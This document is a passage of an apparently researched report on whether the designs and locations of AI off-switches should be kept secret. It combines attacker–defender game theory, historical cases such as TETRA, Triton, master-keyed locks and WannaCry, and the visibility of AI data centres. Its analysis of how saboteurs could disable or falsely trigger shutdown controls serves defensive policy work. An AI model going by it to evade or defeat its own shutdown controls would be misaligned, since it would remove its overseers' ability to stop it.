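Felten argued that armies would follow the same rule if they could. A navy can't protect a troopship with encryption, so it has to keep the ship's route secret. The cables and breakers of an off-switch can't be encrypted either, so an operator may have good reason to hide them, but it can't say how many hours of searching it would take to find them.

Shostack argued in *Swire on Disclosure* that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, which Swire called L. A defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, thinking "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate.

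Publishing details of a defence tells attackers nothing new if they already know them. Shostack pointed out that attackers trade information in an underground market, and that outsiders find it hard to judge how good that market is. Flaws in popular software probably circulate there quickly. Fewer people would have studied a custom-built off-switch, so publishing its flaws would be more likely to tell attackers something new.

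### Two control points

A small example shows how much probing matters. Suppose an off-switch has two control points, either of which can shut the system down, and the operator can harden only one. A saboteur who wants to cause a false activation has time to attack only one point. The attack succeeds 80% of the time on the weak point and 20% on the hardened one.

If the operator announces which point is hardened, the saboteur attacks the other one and succeeds 80% of the time. If the operator tosses a coin to decide which point to harden and keeps the result secret, the saboteur has to guess and succeeds 50% of the time. More generally, if q is the probability that the saboteur picks the weak point, the attack's chance of success is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q.

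If an easy probe always identifies the weak point, q equals 1 and the saboteur's success rate returns to 80%. A probe that is right 80% of the time gives a success rate of 68%, and using the majority result of three such probes raises it to 74% if their errors are independent. An operator who wrongly assumed that nobody was probing would still put the success rate at 50%.

Secrecy also doesn't help if the saboteur can attack both points. If the attacks are independent, at least one succeeds 84% of the time, whether or not the saboteur knows which point is hard to attack. An attacker who wants to prevent a stop has to disable both points, and succeeds 16% of the time with or without that knowledge. So in this example, secrecy helps only against an attacker who has one attempt and needs only one success.

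### When game theory favours disclosure

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, modelled a defender who divides resources among several targets and an attacker who then chooses one to attack. They found that the defender should prefer to make the allocation public, which is the opposite of the conclusion from the coin toss.

In *Choosing What to Protect*, an earlier summary of the same work, Bier (2005) explains why a defender can do at least as well by announcing its allocation as by keeping it secret. It could always announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and it may be able to do better by announcing one that steers the attacker towards a less damaging target.

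Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false activation causes the operator a loss of 100 at a master control and 10 at a minor one. The attacker values these outcomes at 60 and 50, and either attack would succeed half the time. The attacker therefore expects to gain 30 from the master control and 25 from the minor one, and attacks the master control. If the operator publicly reduces the success rate there to 40%, the attacker's expected gain from it falls to 24. The attacker then switches to the minor control, and the operator's expected loss is 5. If the operator keeps the improvement secret, the attacker still attacks the master control, and the expected loss is 40.

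The same effect can work against the defender. Bier notes that a minor target can be "too secure" if its strong protection sends attackers to a more important one. A defender that has spent its budget badly may therefore be better off hiding the fact.

The result depends on several assumptions. The attacker can see the defences perfectly, knows how much the defender values each target, and attacks only one target. The defender is unsure what the attacker wants and can buy any amount of defence, but each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

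The last assumption explains the conflict with the coin toss. Suppose the operator could divide the hardening between the two control points, and half the usual effort cut the saboteur's success rate at a point from 80% to 40%. The operator could then harden both points halfway and publish everything, and the saboteur would succeed 40% of the time at either one, compared with 50% under a secret coin toss. But if half the effort gives no protection, the operator has to choose one point to harden and should hide its choice.

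In Bier's example, an airline security agency with enough air marshals for only a third of flights cannot spread them evenly, so it keeps secret which flights have one. If it could afford a marshal for every flight, visibly armed marshals might deter attackers better.

Bier lists other situations in which the argument for disclosure may fail. An attacker who doesn't know which targets are valuable could find out by seeing what the defender protects. In that case, the defender might hide its defences or set up decoys, such as "honeypot" computers that lure hackers away from real data. Some hackers also prefer well-defended targets because they enjoy the challenge, so announcing strong defences could attract them.

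### Partial secrecy

A defender can publish how much protection it has while hiding where that protection is. In *Secrecy in Defensive Allocations as a Strategy for Achieving More Cost-Effective Attacker Deterrence*, Dighe, Zhuang and Bier (2009) found that this can deter attackers more cheaply than full disclosure.

In the example of the two control points, suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the saboteur and attempting one costs 60, including the risk of arrest.

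| What the saboteur knows | Expected gain before costs | Expected gain after costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which point is hard | 80 | 20 | Attack |
| One point is hard, but not which | 50 | −10 | Stay away |
| Nothing, and assumes both are weak | 80 | 20 | Attack |

To deter the saboteur, the operator would have to harden both points under full disclosure, but only one under partial secrecy, where it announces that one point is hardened without saying which. Complete secrecy fails because the saboteur doesn't know that either point is hardened. Partial secrecy works only if the saboteur believes the announcement, can't easily find out which point is hardened, and has enough to lose by attacking that a 50% chance of success isn't worth it.

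Secrecy can also help when attackers are unsure what kind of defender they face. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) studies a defender with private information, such as how valuable its target is or how well its defences work. In each period, the defender chooses between a lasting investment and a short-term measure such as police patrols, then tells the truth about its choice, lies about it, or says nothing. The attacker decides whether to attack and learns from both the announcement and the result of any attack.

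Some defenders did better by hiding or misrepresenting their choice, even when honesty was no more expensive, because they could pass for defenders that were less attractive to attack. In one version of the model, however, the attacker sees each period's defences at the start of the next, so the trick works for at most one period. The model is too complicated to solve in general, so Zhuang and colleagues rely on numerical examples, which show that secrecy can be the best policy but not how often it is.

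If each drill or real stop reveals how an off-switch works, the secret may last only until the next one. An operator with a poor off-switch has more to gain from secrecy than one with a good off-switch, so outsiders should not take secrecy as evidence that the off-switch is good.

### Hidden car trackers

Car owners have tested partial secrecy on a large scale. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in one of many possible places in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. Thieves may know that some cars have Lojack, but they can't tell from the outside which ones do.

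In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) investigated whether Lojack reduced theft overall. Lojack entered American markets at different times, starting with Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994, so they could compare car theft with and without it. Theft fell sharply where Lojack became available, while rates of other crimes changed little. They estimated that in high-crime areas, an additional unit produced social benefits worth fifteen times its cost.

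NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) gives more figures from the working paper. Every three units installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year. Car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area since Lojack's arrival, though other causes may have contributed. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. Lojack owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because most of it came from preventing thefts of other people's cars.

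In Mexico, it was easy to tell which cars had the same technology. Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars with its own earlier trend, rather than with unprotected cars, because thieves might have switched to those. Theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 cars a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, which offset 18% of the reduction.

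The Mexican programme therefore deterred thieves without secrecy, and most of the thefts it prevented did not happen elsewhere instead. But it harmed owners without the device, whereas the American programme protected them too. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this difference to whether thieves could tell which cars had the device. The two countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

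A regulator could copy the American programme by announcing that some unnamed data centres have an extra, hidden way to stop their AI systems. Intruders would then have reason to be cautious at every site. A company acting alone has less incentive to do this, since much of the benefit would go to its competitors. It might prefer to advertise its own strong protection and let attackers go elsewhere.

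The analogy with car theft is weaker for a determined attacker targeting one particular data centre. Car thieves can usually find another car, and they risk arrest if they guess wrong. They also steal for profit, so a modest increase in risk may put them off. A hostile state might accept a much greater risk to disable a rival's off-switch.

### Can confidential review replace public review?

The two-point example has so far left out the main benefit of openness, which is that outsiders can find flaws. Suppose the operator publishes everything, and public review cuts the saboteur's chance of success at the weak point from 80% to 40%. The saboteur now knows which point is weak but succeeds only 40% of the time, compared with 50% under secrecy alone, so the operator is better off.

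Now suppose the operator hires outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. They find the same flaws, the operator fixes them, and nothing leaks. The saboteur has to guess which of two points to attack. An attack has a 40% chance of success at one and a 20% chance at the other, so a random guess succeeds 30% of the time.

This figure assumes that a few hired reviewers are as good as everyone who might have read a public design, and that the operator fixes what the reviewers find without public pressure. The table shows what happens if confidential review achieves only part of the improvement that public review would have.

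| Share of the improvement achieved | Saboteur's success if the secret holds | Saboteur's success if the secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 40% |
| Three-quarters | 35% | 50% |
| Half | 40% | 60% |
| None | 50% | 80% |

Public review gives 40%, so confidential review is better only if it achieves more than half of the improvement and the secret holds. If it achieves three-quarters of the improvement, it remains better as long as the chance of a leak is below one in three. A successful probe counts as a leak because the saboteur learns the same thing.

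If the reviewers' report leaked before the operator had made the repairs, the saboteur would have a list of working attacks, and the outcome could be worse than any of these figures show.

The operator could also reach 30% without confidential reviewers by publishing the designs of both the weak and the hard control points and keeping secret only which one is where. Public review would reduce the weak point's risk to 40%, and the saboteur would still have to guess which point is the weak one. This works only if nobody can tell the two points apart from the outside and the operator can repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

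### AI that finds flaws cheaply

AI models make it easier to search published code for weaknesses, so disclosure may help attackers more than it used to. They also make secrets harder to keep, because an attacker who steals a controller could use a model to analyse its software, or to design probes and interpret the responses. Defenders can use the same tools, and they have the advantage of seeing the design first.

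The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how this can turn into a race. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, an open-source programming language. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) says that researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and that its maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK, 2026).

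This was an example of Swire's Information Sharing case, because a huge number of site owners needed the warning and nobody could warn them without also informing attackers. A company with one custom-built off-switch could fix a flaw before telling anyone. If a shutdown mechanism were built into millions of chips, warning their owners would also inform attackers, as it did with PHP. Until the owners installed the fix, they would have to choose between pausing their AI systems and running them with an unreliable off-switch.

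Open review worked better for HAWK, a signature scheme that Anthropic's researchers weakened with a model's help. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* notes that HAWK was fairly far along in the evaluation for a future standard, but no standard had adopted it. The attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, so a version meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. Because the scheme was public, outsiders could find the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK.

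AI could also narrow the gap between confidential and public review. If an operator can run a model that finds most of the flaws the public would find, the operator can get most of the improvement without publishing the design. But a single model may repeatedly miss the same kind of flaw, and an attacker with a better model might find it. Using several models from different developers would reduce this risk, but would also mean trusting more companies with the design.

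Mathematical proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw in software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years. If a proof rules out a kind of flaw, an attacker gains nothing by searching the code for it, so publishing the code is less risky. Outsiders also need the code to check that the proof applies to it.

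An off-switch's controller is a good candidate for formal verification because it can be small and has only one job. The operator would still have to prove the right property. One of the proofs for the 123 libraries shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A similar proof for a controller would not show that it stops the AI system when three key holders sign the command.

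## What happened when protective designs were hidden, and when shut-off controls were openly known?

Older technologies provide some evidence about how long a design will stay secret and how often people will misuse a control that everyone knows about, which can't be worked out from game theory alone. Several protective designs stayed secret for decades before outsiders examined them. Some shut-off controls were public from the start because train drivers or factory workers had to be able to use them.

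### The secret ciphers in police radios

Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use TETRA, a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued in 1995. Most of the standard is public, but ETSI kept the encryption algorithms secret and showed them only to radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement. Manufacturers also had to protect their radios against reverse engineering (working out a design by studying the finished product).

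In January 2021, three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, set out to recover the algorithms, which had been secret for a quarter of a century. They extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio bought online, and by December they were reporting flaws to the Dutch national cybersecurity centre.

The researchers announced five flaws in July 2023. One was in TEA1, a cipher that many railways, pipelines and power grids use. Its keys were 80 bits long, but a hidden step reduced their effective length to 32 bits, which makes an attacker's search about 280 trillion times shorter. The researchers could find a key in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. They repeated the attack on a laptop from 1998 after some people suggested that 32 bits might have been enough in the 1990s.

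In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, explained that the designers had weakened TEA1 because export rules would not have allowed a full-strength cipher. Manufacturers knew this and could have told their customers, according to an ETSI spokeswoman, but the customers had no way to check for themselves. A railway that bought radios with an 80-bit key would reasonably have assumed it was getting 80 bits of protection.

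The flaws matter for shutdown controls because some power companies send commands to substations over TETRA. Midnight Blue warned that an attacker could inject a command to open a circuit breaker. Murgatroyd thought this would be much harder than eavesdropping, since the attacker would need a false base station, but the researchers disagreed. TETRA also has its own off-switch, which lets a network disable a lost or stolen radio.

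Secrecy doesn't explain every flaw. Murgatroyd pointed out that apart from the weakness in TEA1, the problems were in the protocol, which was already public. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, agree that researchers could have found one of the worst flaws without access to the secret algorithms. But they suspect that the closed parts of TETRA discouraged people from studying the open parts. An operator that publishes most of an off-switch's design but withholds an essential piece may therefore get little useful review of the rest.

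Meijer and colleagues also argue that confidentiality agreements probably hinder academics more than spies or criminals, who can steal a document or take a radio apart without worrying about the law. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the five flaws before 2023. But most of the attacks are difficult or impossible to detect, so nobody knows how much harm the secrecy did.

The researchers at Midnight Blue used coordinated disclosure, but they waited 19 months after first contacting the Dutch authorities, whose guidelines suggest six months for hardware. They wanted to give radio users time to respond, but they also had to reach users whom nobody could identify privately. Manufacturers could fix some of the flaws with software updates. For TEA1, the researchers recommended adding a layer of end-to-end encryption. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) describes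 how, two years later, they found flaws in proprietary end-to-end encryption too.

ETSI had already developed three replacement algorithms and planned to keep them secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. Customers and some ETSI members objected. In October 2023, about 30 member organisations agreed to publish all seven algorithms, old and new, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. ETSI (2023) said that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a system is widely used.

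TEA3, which emergency services outside Europe use, has fared better under scrutiny. One of its components looked so odd that a cryptographer told Zero Day it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within about a year. British government cryptographers had privately assured Murgatroyd that it was not a weakness. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* later found more strange structure in the cipher but no practical attack, so the assurance has held up so far. But outsiders had little reason to trust it at the time, because government experts had also helped design TEA1.

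### Master-keyed locks

In many offices and apartment buildings, each lock opens with its own key and with a master key that opens every lock. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, worked out how someone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key. Blaze (2003) warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that the method required little skill and left no evidence. Schwartz (2003) reported in *Master Key Copying Revealed* that a locks expert gave the instructions to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key.

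Blaze first warned lock companies, police and security specialists privately. He went public in January 2003, after finding signs that the details were already circulating underground.

Many locksmiths were furious. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) reports that most of their letters made two contradictory complaints: that everyone already knew about the technique, and that it was too dangerous to publish. Both could be true if "everyone" meant locksmiths. An instructor at the lock company Schlage told Schwartz that he taught it to his students. Darlington, who had worked as a locksmith, recalled in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* (2003) that anyone who had taken the trade association's course knew it. Some of Blaze's acquaintances had used a version of it to get into their college dormitories.

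Locksmiths, students and probably burglars knew the technique, but the security managers who chose locks for buildings generally did not. Blaze was told that the industry had known about it for more than fifty years without warning its customers. Designs that resist the technique existed but sold poorly.

Better information might not have changed that as much as Blaze hoped. Schlage's instructor said the company recommended locks whose blank keys were harder to buy. These locks added only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of each door, but builders often refused them. Those builders may not have known how easily someone could make a master key, so we can't infer from their refusal what well-informed customers would have done.

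The locksmiths' best argument was that flawed locks are expensive to fix. A software company can send out a repair over the internet, but someone has to replace a lock by hand. If owners can't afford that, publishing the flaw mainly helps burglars. Years later, Blaze conceded in an online discussion that keeping quiet "kind of worked, for about a hundred years". He still rejects the locksmiths' argument and thinks the internet has made that kind of secrecy impossible. He apparently also wrote, in a reply in the same discussion, that no study has found a significant link between open or closed source code and better security.

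Blaze advised building owners who could not give up master keys to use separate master systems for different floors or groups, so that one copied key would not open the whole building. An AI company could likewise use separate stop keys for separate data centres.

When Blaze later wrote a paper about safes, some locksmiths were just as angry. Yet he had concluded that safes mostly do their job, even against someone who knows the trade's secrets, as he explained in *The second sincerest form of flattery* (Blaze, 2005). Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. A bank can compare that time with how long its guards take to arrive, without assuming that the burglar is ignorant.

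### The attack on a refinery's shutdown system

A refinery's automatic shutdown system relies on safety controllers, small computers that monitor conditions such as temperature and pressure. In 2017, attackers installed malware on such controllers at a refinery in the Middle East. Midnight Blue (2018) describes this malware, Triton, as the first publicly known to target safety controllers.

Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, had not published the protocol engineers used to program them, and the protocol had no authentication. Unless the refinery had restricted which computers could connect, a controller would accept a new program from any computer on its network that sent the right messages. The attackers only had to learn what those messages looked like, which they did by reverse engineering. SecurityWeek reports that they studied a legitimate file to learn how the devices worked.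 It also reports that the malware used a previously unknown flaw in older versions of the product, although Midnight Blue's analysis had found no such flaw.

A US indictment accuses a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part in the attack on the refinery. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted to disable the safety system while making it appear to work normally. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers shut the refinery down twice when there was no emergency. Each controller has three processors that compare their results, and a mismatch reportedly triggered the shutdown process. After the two shutdowns, the owner began to investigate.

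The refinery was lucky that the malware had a fault, because a more careful attacker might have left the safety system disabled for months without anyone noticing. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in a position that allowed changes.

Copies of the malware became publicly available soon after the attack came to light. Other attackers no longer had to reverse-engineer the protocol, so the protocol's secrecy no longer protected any plant with similar controllers. Midnight Blue notes that to cause physical damage, attackers would still need detailed knowledge of each plant they targeted, including its equipment and other safeguards.

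The same would apply to AI off-switches. A stop protocol shared by thousands of data centres would be hard to keep secret. The breaker wiring in one data centre is useful only to someone attacking that building, so fewer people will have a reason to find it out, and it may stay secret longer.

### Skipjack, a secret cipher that held up

Skipjack, like TEA1, was a secret cipher with an 80-bit key, but it held up much better after it was published. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it in the 1980s. In 1993, the government announced that it would use Skipjack in the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that would let investigators with legal authority recover the key. The NSA classified the cipher partly to prevent people from building compatible devices without the recovery feature.

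The government invited five outside cryptographers to examine Skipjack and published their interim report that July. They found no significant risk that anyone would discover a shortcut for breaking the cipher, and they expected that trying every key would remain impractical for 30 to 40 years. They also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within months, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, though it was only slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical shortcut against all 32 rounds, so the reviewers' verdict on shortcuts has held up, though the safety margin looks thin. The key length has become less adequate, and US standards stopped allowing Skipjack for new encryption after 2010.

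The five cryptographers who reviewed Skipjack confidentially told the public how strong the cipher was without revealing how it worked. If independent reviewers had examined TEA1 in the same way and been free to report their conclusions, they could have warned railways and utilities that its keys provided only 32 bits of security, and ETSI could still have kept the algorithm secret.

The cryptographers had only weeks for the review and relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluations. Their interim report covered the cipher but not the whole Clipper system. In 1994 Blaze, who later studied the locks, found without knowing how Skipjack worked that users could defeat the chip's key recovery feature because a checksum was too short.

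The review did little to persuade the public. Sceptics had to trust five people the government had chosen, and many objected to the government's access to keys even if the cipher was good. The Clipper chip failed commercially.

### The Polish radio stop

Any train or railway post in Poland can send an emergency radio signal that stops all the trains nearby, for example after a driver sees an obstruction on the track. The railway deliberately made the signal easy to send. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, explained the system in The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*. The signal is analogue and has no authentication.

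In August 2023, unauthorised people sent the signal repeatedly over several days, stopping or delaying nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Railway staff also heard the Russian national anthem on their radios. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023) says that the domestic security agency opened an investigation and an official mentioned Russian attempts to destabilise the country. Police then arrested two Polish men, one of them a police officer, over three of the signals. A leading cybersecurity website thought the incidents were probably a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

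The railway could not have kept the signal secret for long, because every driver has to know about it and anyone with a suitable radio can record it. Authentication would have been more useful, and it need not slow down a driver in an emergency. The driver could press the same button, and the radio could automatically add a code calculated from a stored key.

But every radio on the network would then need a working key. A driver whose key had expired might be unable to warn an oncoming train, and a thief could still misuse a stolen radio until the railway disabled it. Replacing the equipment also takes years. Poland had already promised to upgrade its railways by 2025, mostly to encrypted digital radios.

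### Pipeline valves

On October 11, 2016, five climate activists entered fenced sites in four American states and closed shut-off valves on pipelines that carry oil from Canada. The pipelines could carry about 2.8 million barrels a day, roughly 15% of US oil consumption. Flow resumed within hours.

The activists did not need secret information. Pipeline companies put up markers with their names and telephone numbers so that people don't accidentally dig into buried pipes. The valves stand above ground. Hiding them might have delayed a few protesters, but removing the markers would have made accidents with excavators more likely.

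The companies relied on fences and padlocks to keep intruders away from the valves. Stronger locks or a faster response by guards might have helped. The risk of arrest did not deter the activists, who filmed themselves and waited for the police. The kind of deterrence that worked against car thieves has little effect on people who want publicity.

The activists had telephoned the companies a few minutes before they acted, since closing a valve on a running pipeline could rupture it. Enbridge, which operated two of the lines, shut them down from its control room. An unverified telephone call had in effect worked as a stop command. The company's caution was sensible because it could not tell whether someone was about to close a valve by hand. An AI company that pauses its systems whenever it is in doubt could face the same problem, because someone might be able to stop them just by making a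 believable threat, however well the company protects its keys.

### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry was a computer worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it to study the worm's spread. Each new copy shut itself down if it received a reply from that address, so he had activated a kill switch by accident.

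The switch had no authentication, so anyone could have registered the address, which in this case was fortunate. Once the news was out, other hackers flooded the website with traffic from hijacked devices, apparently to knock it offline so that the worm would spread again. Defenders kept the site running. Other people released versions of the worm that used a different address or had no working kill switch.

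Publicity helped the attackers here, because it revealed which website to flood. But defenders needed the same information. Some organisations had blocked the address because it was associated with malware, which stopped the kill switch from working on their networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised them to unblock it, which required naming the address.

Authentication would not have protected the website from a flood of traffic. The attackers only had to block the message, as with any switch that waits for one.

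### Emergency power-off buttons in data centres

Many data centres have a button that cuts the power to an entire room, mainly to protect firefighters and anyone at risk of electrocution. The US National Electrical Code used to require the controls at the main exit doors of computer rooms built under its special rules. Someone fleeing a fire would pass them, and firefighters would know where to look.

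People also expect a button beside a door to open it. Visitors and contractors have cut the power to data centres by mistaking the emergency power-off button for the door release. The blogging site LiveJournal blamed a long outage in January 2005 on someone pressing the emergency button at its hosting company. Backup generators don't help, because the button is meant to cut off backup power too.

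A plastic cover is often a better way to prevent accidental presses than hiding the button. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people have access to a room and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of pressing the button by mistake. The yearly risk of an accidental shutdown is then about 2%. A cover that prevents nine out of ten of these mistakes reduces the risk to about 0.2%, and delays someone who needs the button by only a second or two. A clear label and an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover would reduce the risk further.

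The 2011 edition of the code let operators put the controls elsewhere if authorised staff and emergency responders could easily reach them. Some critical sites could omit the controls entirely if they had an approved shutdown procedure, fire protection, and qualified staff on hand at all hours to meet the responders. The code had moved from making the switch visible to everyone towards making it known to the people who would need it. It required round-the-clock staffing because this approach works only if those people are always available.

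### Why machines have marked emergency stops

If a machine catches a worker's sleeve, the nearest person may have only seconds to stop it. That person could be a visitor who has never seen the machine. They would not have time to look for a hidden control or remember a password.

Industrial standards make emergency stops look alike. ISO 13850, the international standard for them, requires a red control, on a yellow background where practicable, that a single action can operate. The stop overrides the machine's other functions. Releasing the button must not restart the machine by itself, so a worker who presses it doesn't have to worry that someone else will accidentally undo the stop.

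The standard also covers buttons that look usable but aren't connected, such as one on an unplugged portable control panel. Designers have to prevent people from confusing them with working buttons. In an emergency, a disconnected button can be worse than none, because people may waste time pressing it and assume the machine is about to stop.

Factories generally manage without authentication on their stop buttons. A person has to stand beside the machine to press the button, others can usually see who did it, and the stop affects only that machine or production line. Designers can also put a collar around the button to prevent accidental presses.

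Pressing a data centre's power-off button can cut off thousands of customers who are nowhere near the building. The Polish radio signal reached trains that the sender could not see, and the pipeline valves affected refineries hundreds of miles away. The case for authentication gets stronger the further a stop reaches beyond what its user can see. A technician could reasonably have an unlocked button for one robot arm in an AI laboratory, but a command that stops a model for every customer should require authentication.

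### Publicity or missing authentication?

The cases differ in what people knew and in how the controls checked who was using them.

| Case | What outsiders knew | Authentication | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA | The protocol, but not the algorithms until 2023 | Yes, with flaws | Exposure to eavesdropping and possibly forged commands, with no confirmed attacks |
| Master-keyed locks | Locksmiths and some students knew the flaw, but most building managers did not | A key that others could work out | Risk of unauthorised entry |
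| Triton | The product, but not its protocol | None by default | An attempted failure to stop became two false activations |
| Skipjack | The key length and purpose, then the full design from 1998 | Not a control, but its secret key protected messages | No practical shortcut, though the key length became outdated |
| Polish radio stop | How to send the signal | None | False activation |
| Pipeline valves | Location and purpose | Only fences and padlocks | False activation |
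| WannaCry | Nothing at first, then the web address | None | Attackers tried to cause a failure to stop |
| Data centre power-off buttons | Location, though not always purpose | Usually none | Accidental false activation |
| Emergency stops on machines | Location, purpose and how to use them | None | Occasional false activation, usually with limited effects |

Neither the refinery system that Triton attacked nor the Polish railway's radio stop authenticated commands, and attacks on both got through. Secrecy made the refinery harder to attack, because a skilled team needed time to reverse engineer its protocol, whereas the railway's stop signal was publicly known and sending it took little more than a radio. Good authentication could have stopped both attacks, provided the attackers did not also steal a key.

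Authentication would have helped less in the other cases. It could not have protected WannaCry's kill switch from a flood of traffic, and it would make a machine's emergency stop too slow. An accidental power cut is mainly a problem of labelling and layout. The activists at the pipelines got past locks, and Enbridge stopped two of its lines because of a telephone call.

These cases are a biased sample because people remember failures, and journalists rarely write about an emergency stop that worked or a signal that nobody abused. The Polish incident lasted a few days, and none of the news reports about it include the number of collisions the same signal has prevented.

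Successful secrets are even harder to count, because outsiders may never hear of a design that stays secret and unbroken. Three famous failures could be three out of four secret designs or three out of a thousand. Sometimes people reveal a success years later. In 1978, the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a strong wind could topple the Citicorp tower in New York. Welders reinforced it at night with city officials' knowledge, and the public learned the full story only in 1995.

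Some failures are also missing from the record. An intelligence agency that broke TEA1 in the 1990s would have had good reason to keep quiet, and a burglar with a copied master key would have left no trace. We therefore can't tell from the number of known cases whether secret designs fail more often than public ones. Individual cases are better evidence of how a design fails. For example, a control that accepts commands from anyone can be misused as soon as the wrong person learns how to send one.

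## Should the location of AI off-switches be secret?

The location of an off-switch can mean any of four places: the data centre where the AI system runs, the breaker or valve inside it that cuts the power or fuel, the control room that sends the stop command, and wherever the people who hold the credentials are. An operator can hide some of these places much more easily than others, since a large data centre is visible from space but a key holder's home looks like any other house. Different people also have good reasons to find each one.

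### Data centres

Anyone can look up many of the largest AI data centres online. The research group Epoch AI runs an open database of them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Its researchers find sites through news reports and satellite images, then use public permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

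Cooling equipment is a useful clue in satellite images because AI chips give off so much heat that operators put the equipment on roofs or around the edges of buildings, TechSpot reports. At xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis, Epoch's researchers could see finished battery installations and connected gas turbines, which xAI had put across the state border in Mississippi. They concluded from the images and Elon Musk's public statements that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running. A rival that wanted more information could pay the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells companies a model that also relies on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

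The public map has large gaps. Epoch estimated that in November 2025 the map covered about 15% of the AI computing power chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Some states and towns publish less about construction than others, and satellites can't photograph the inside of a building. A company might be able to hide a few racks of chips in an ordinary warehouse, but not a campus with its own power station.

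Military attack is the most dramatic reason to want secrecy. On March 1, 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed nearby and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline for more than 24 hours, which disrupted banks and payment companies across the Gulf. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it could not restore data held only in one of those zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

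In April, an Iranian general released a video threatening the Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the video opened with a blurred satellite view, then switched to sharp night-vision footage with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The campus covers about 19 square kilometres of desert. Blurring it on a public map evidently didn't hide it from a hostile state, though blurring might hinder a vandal.

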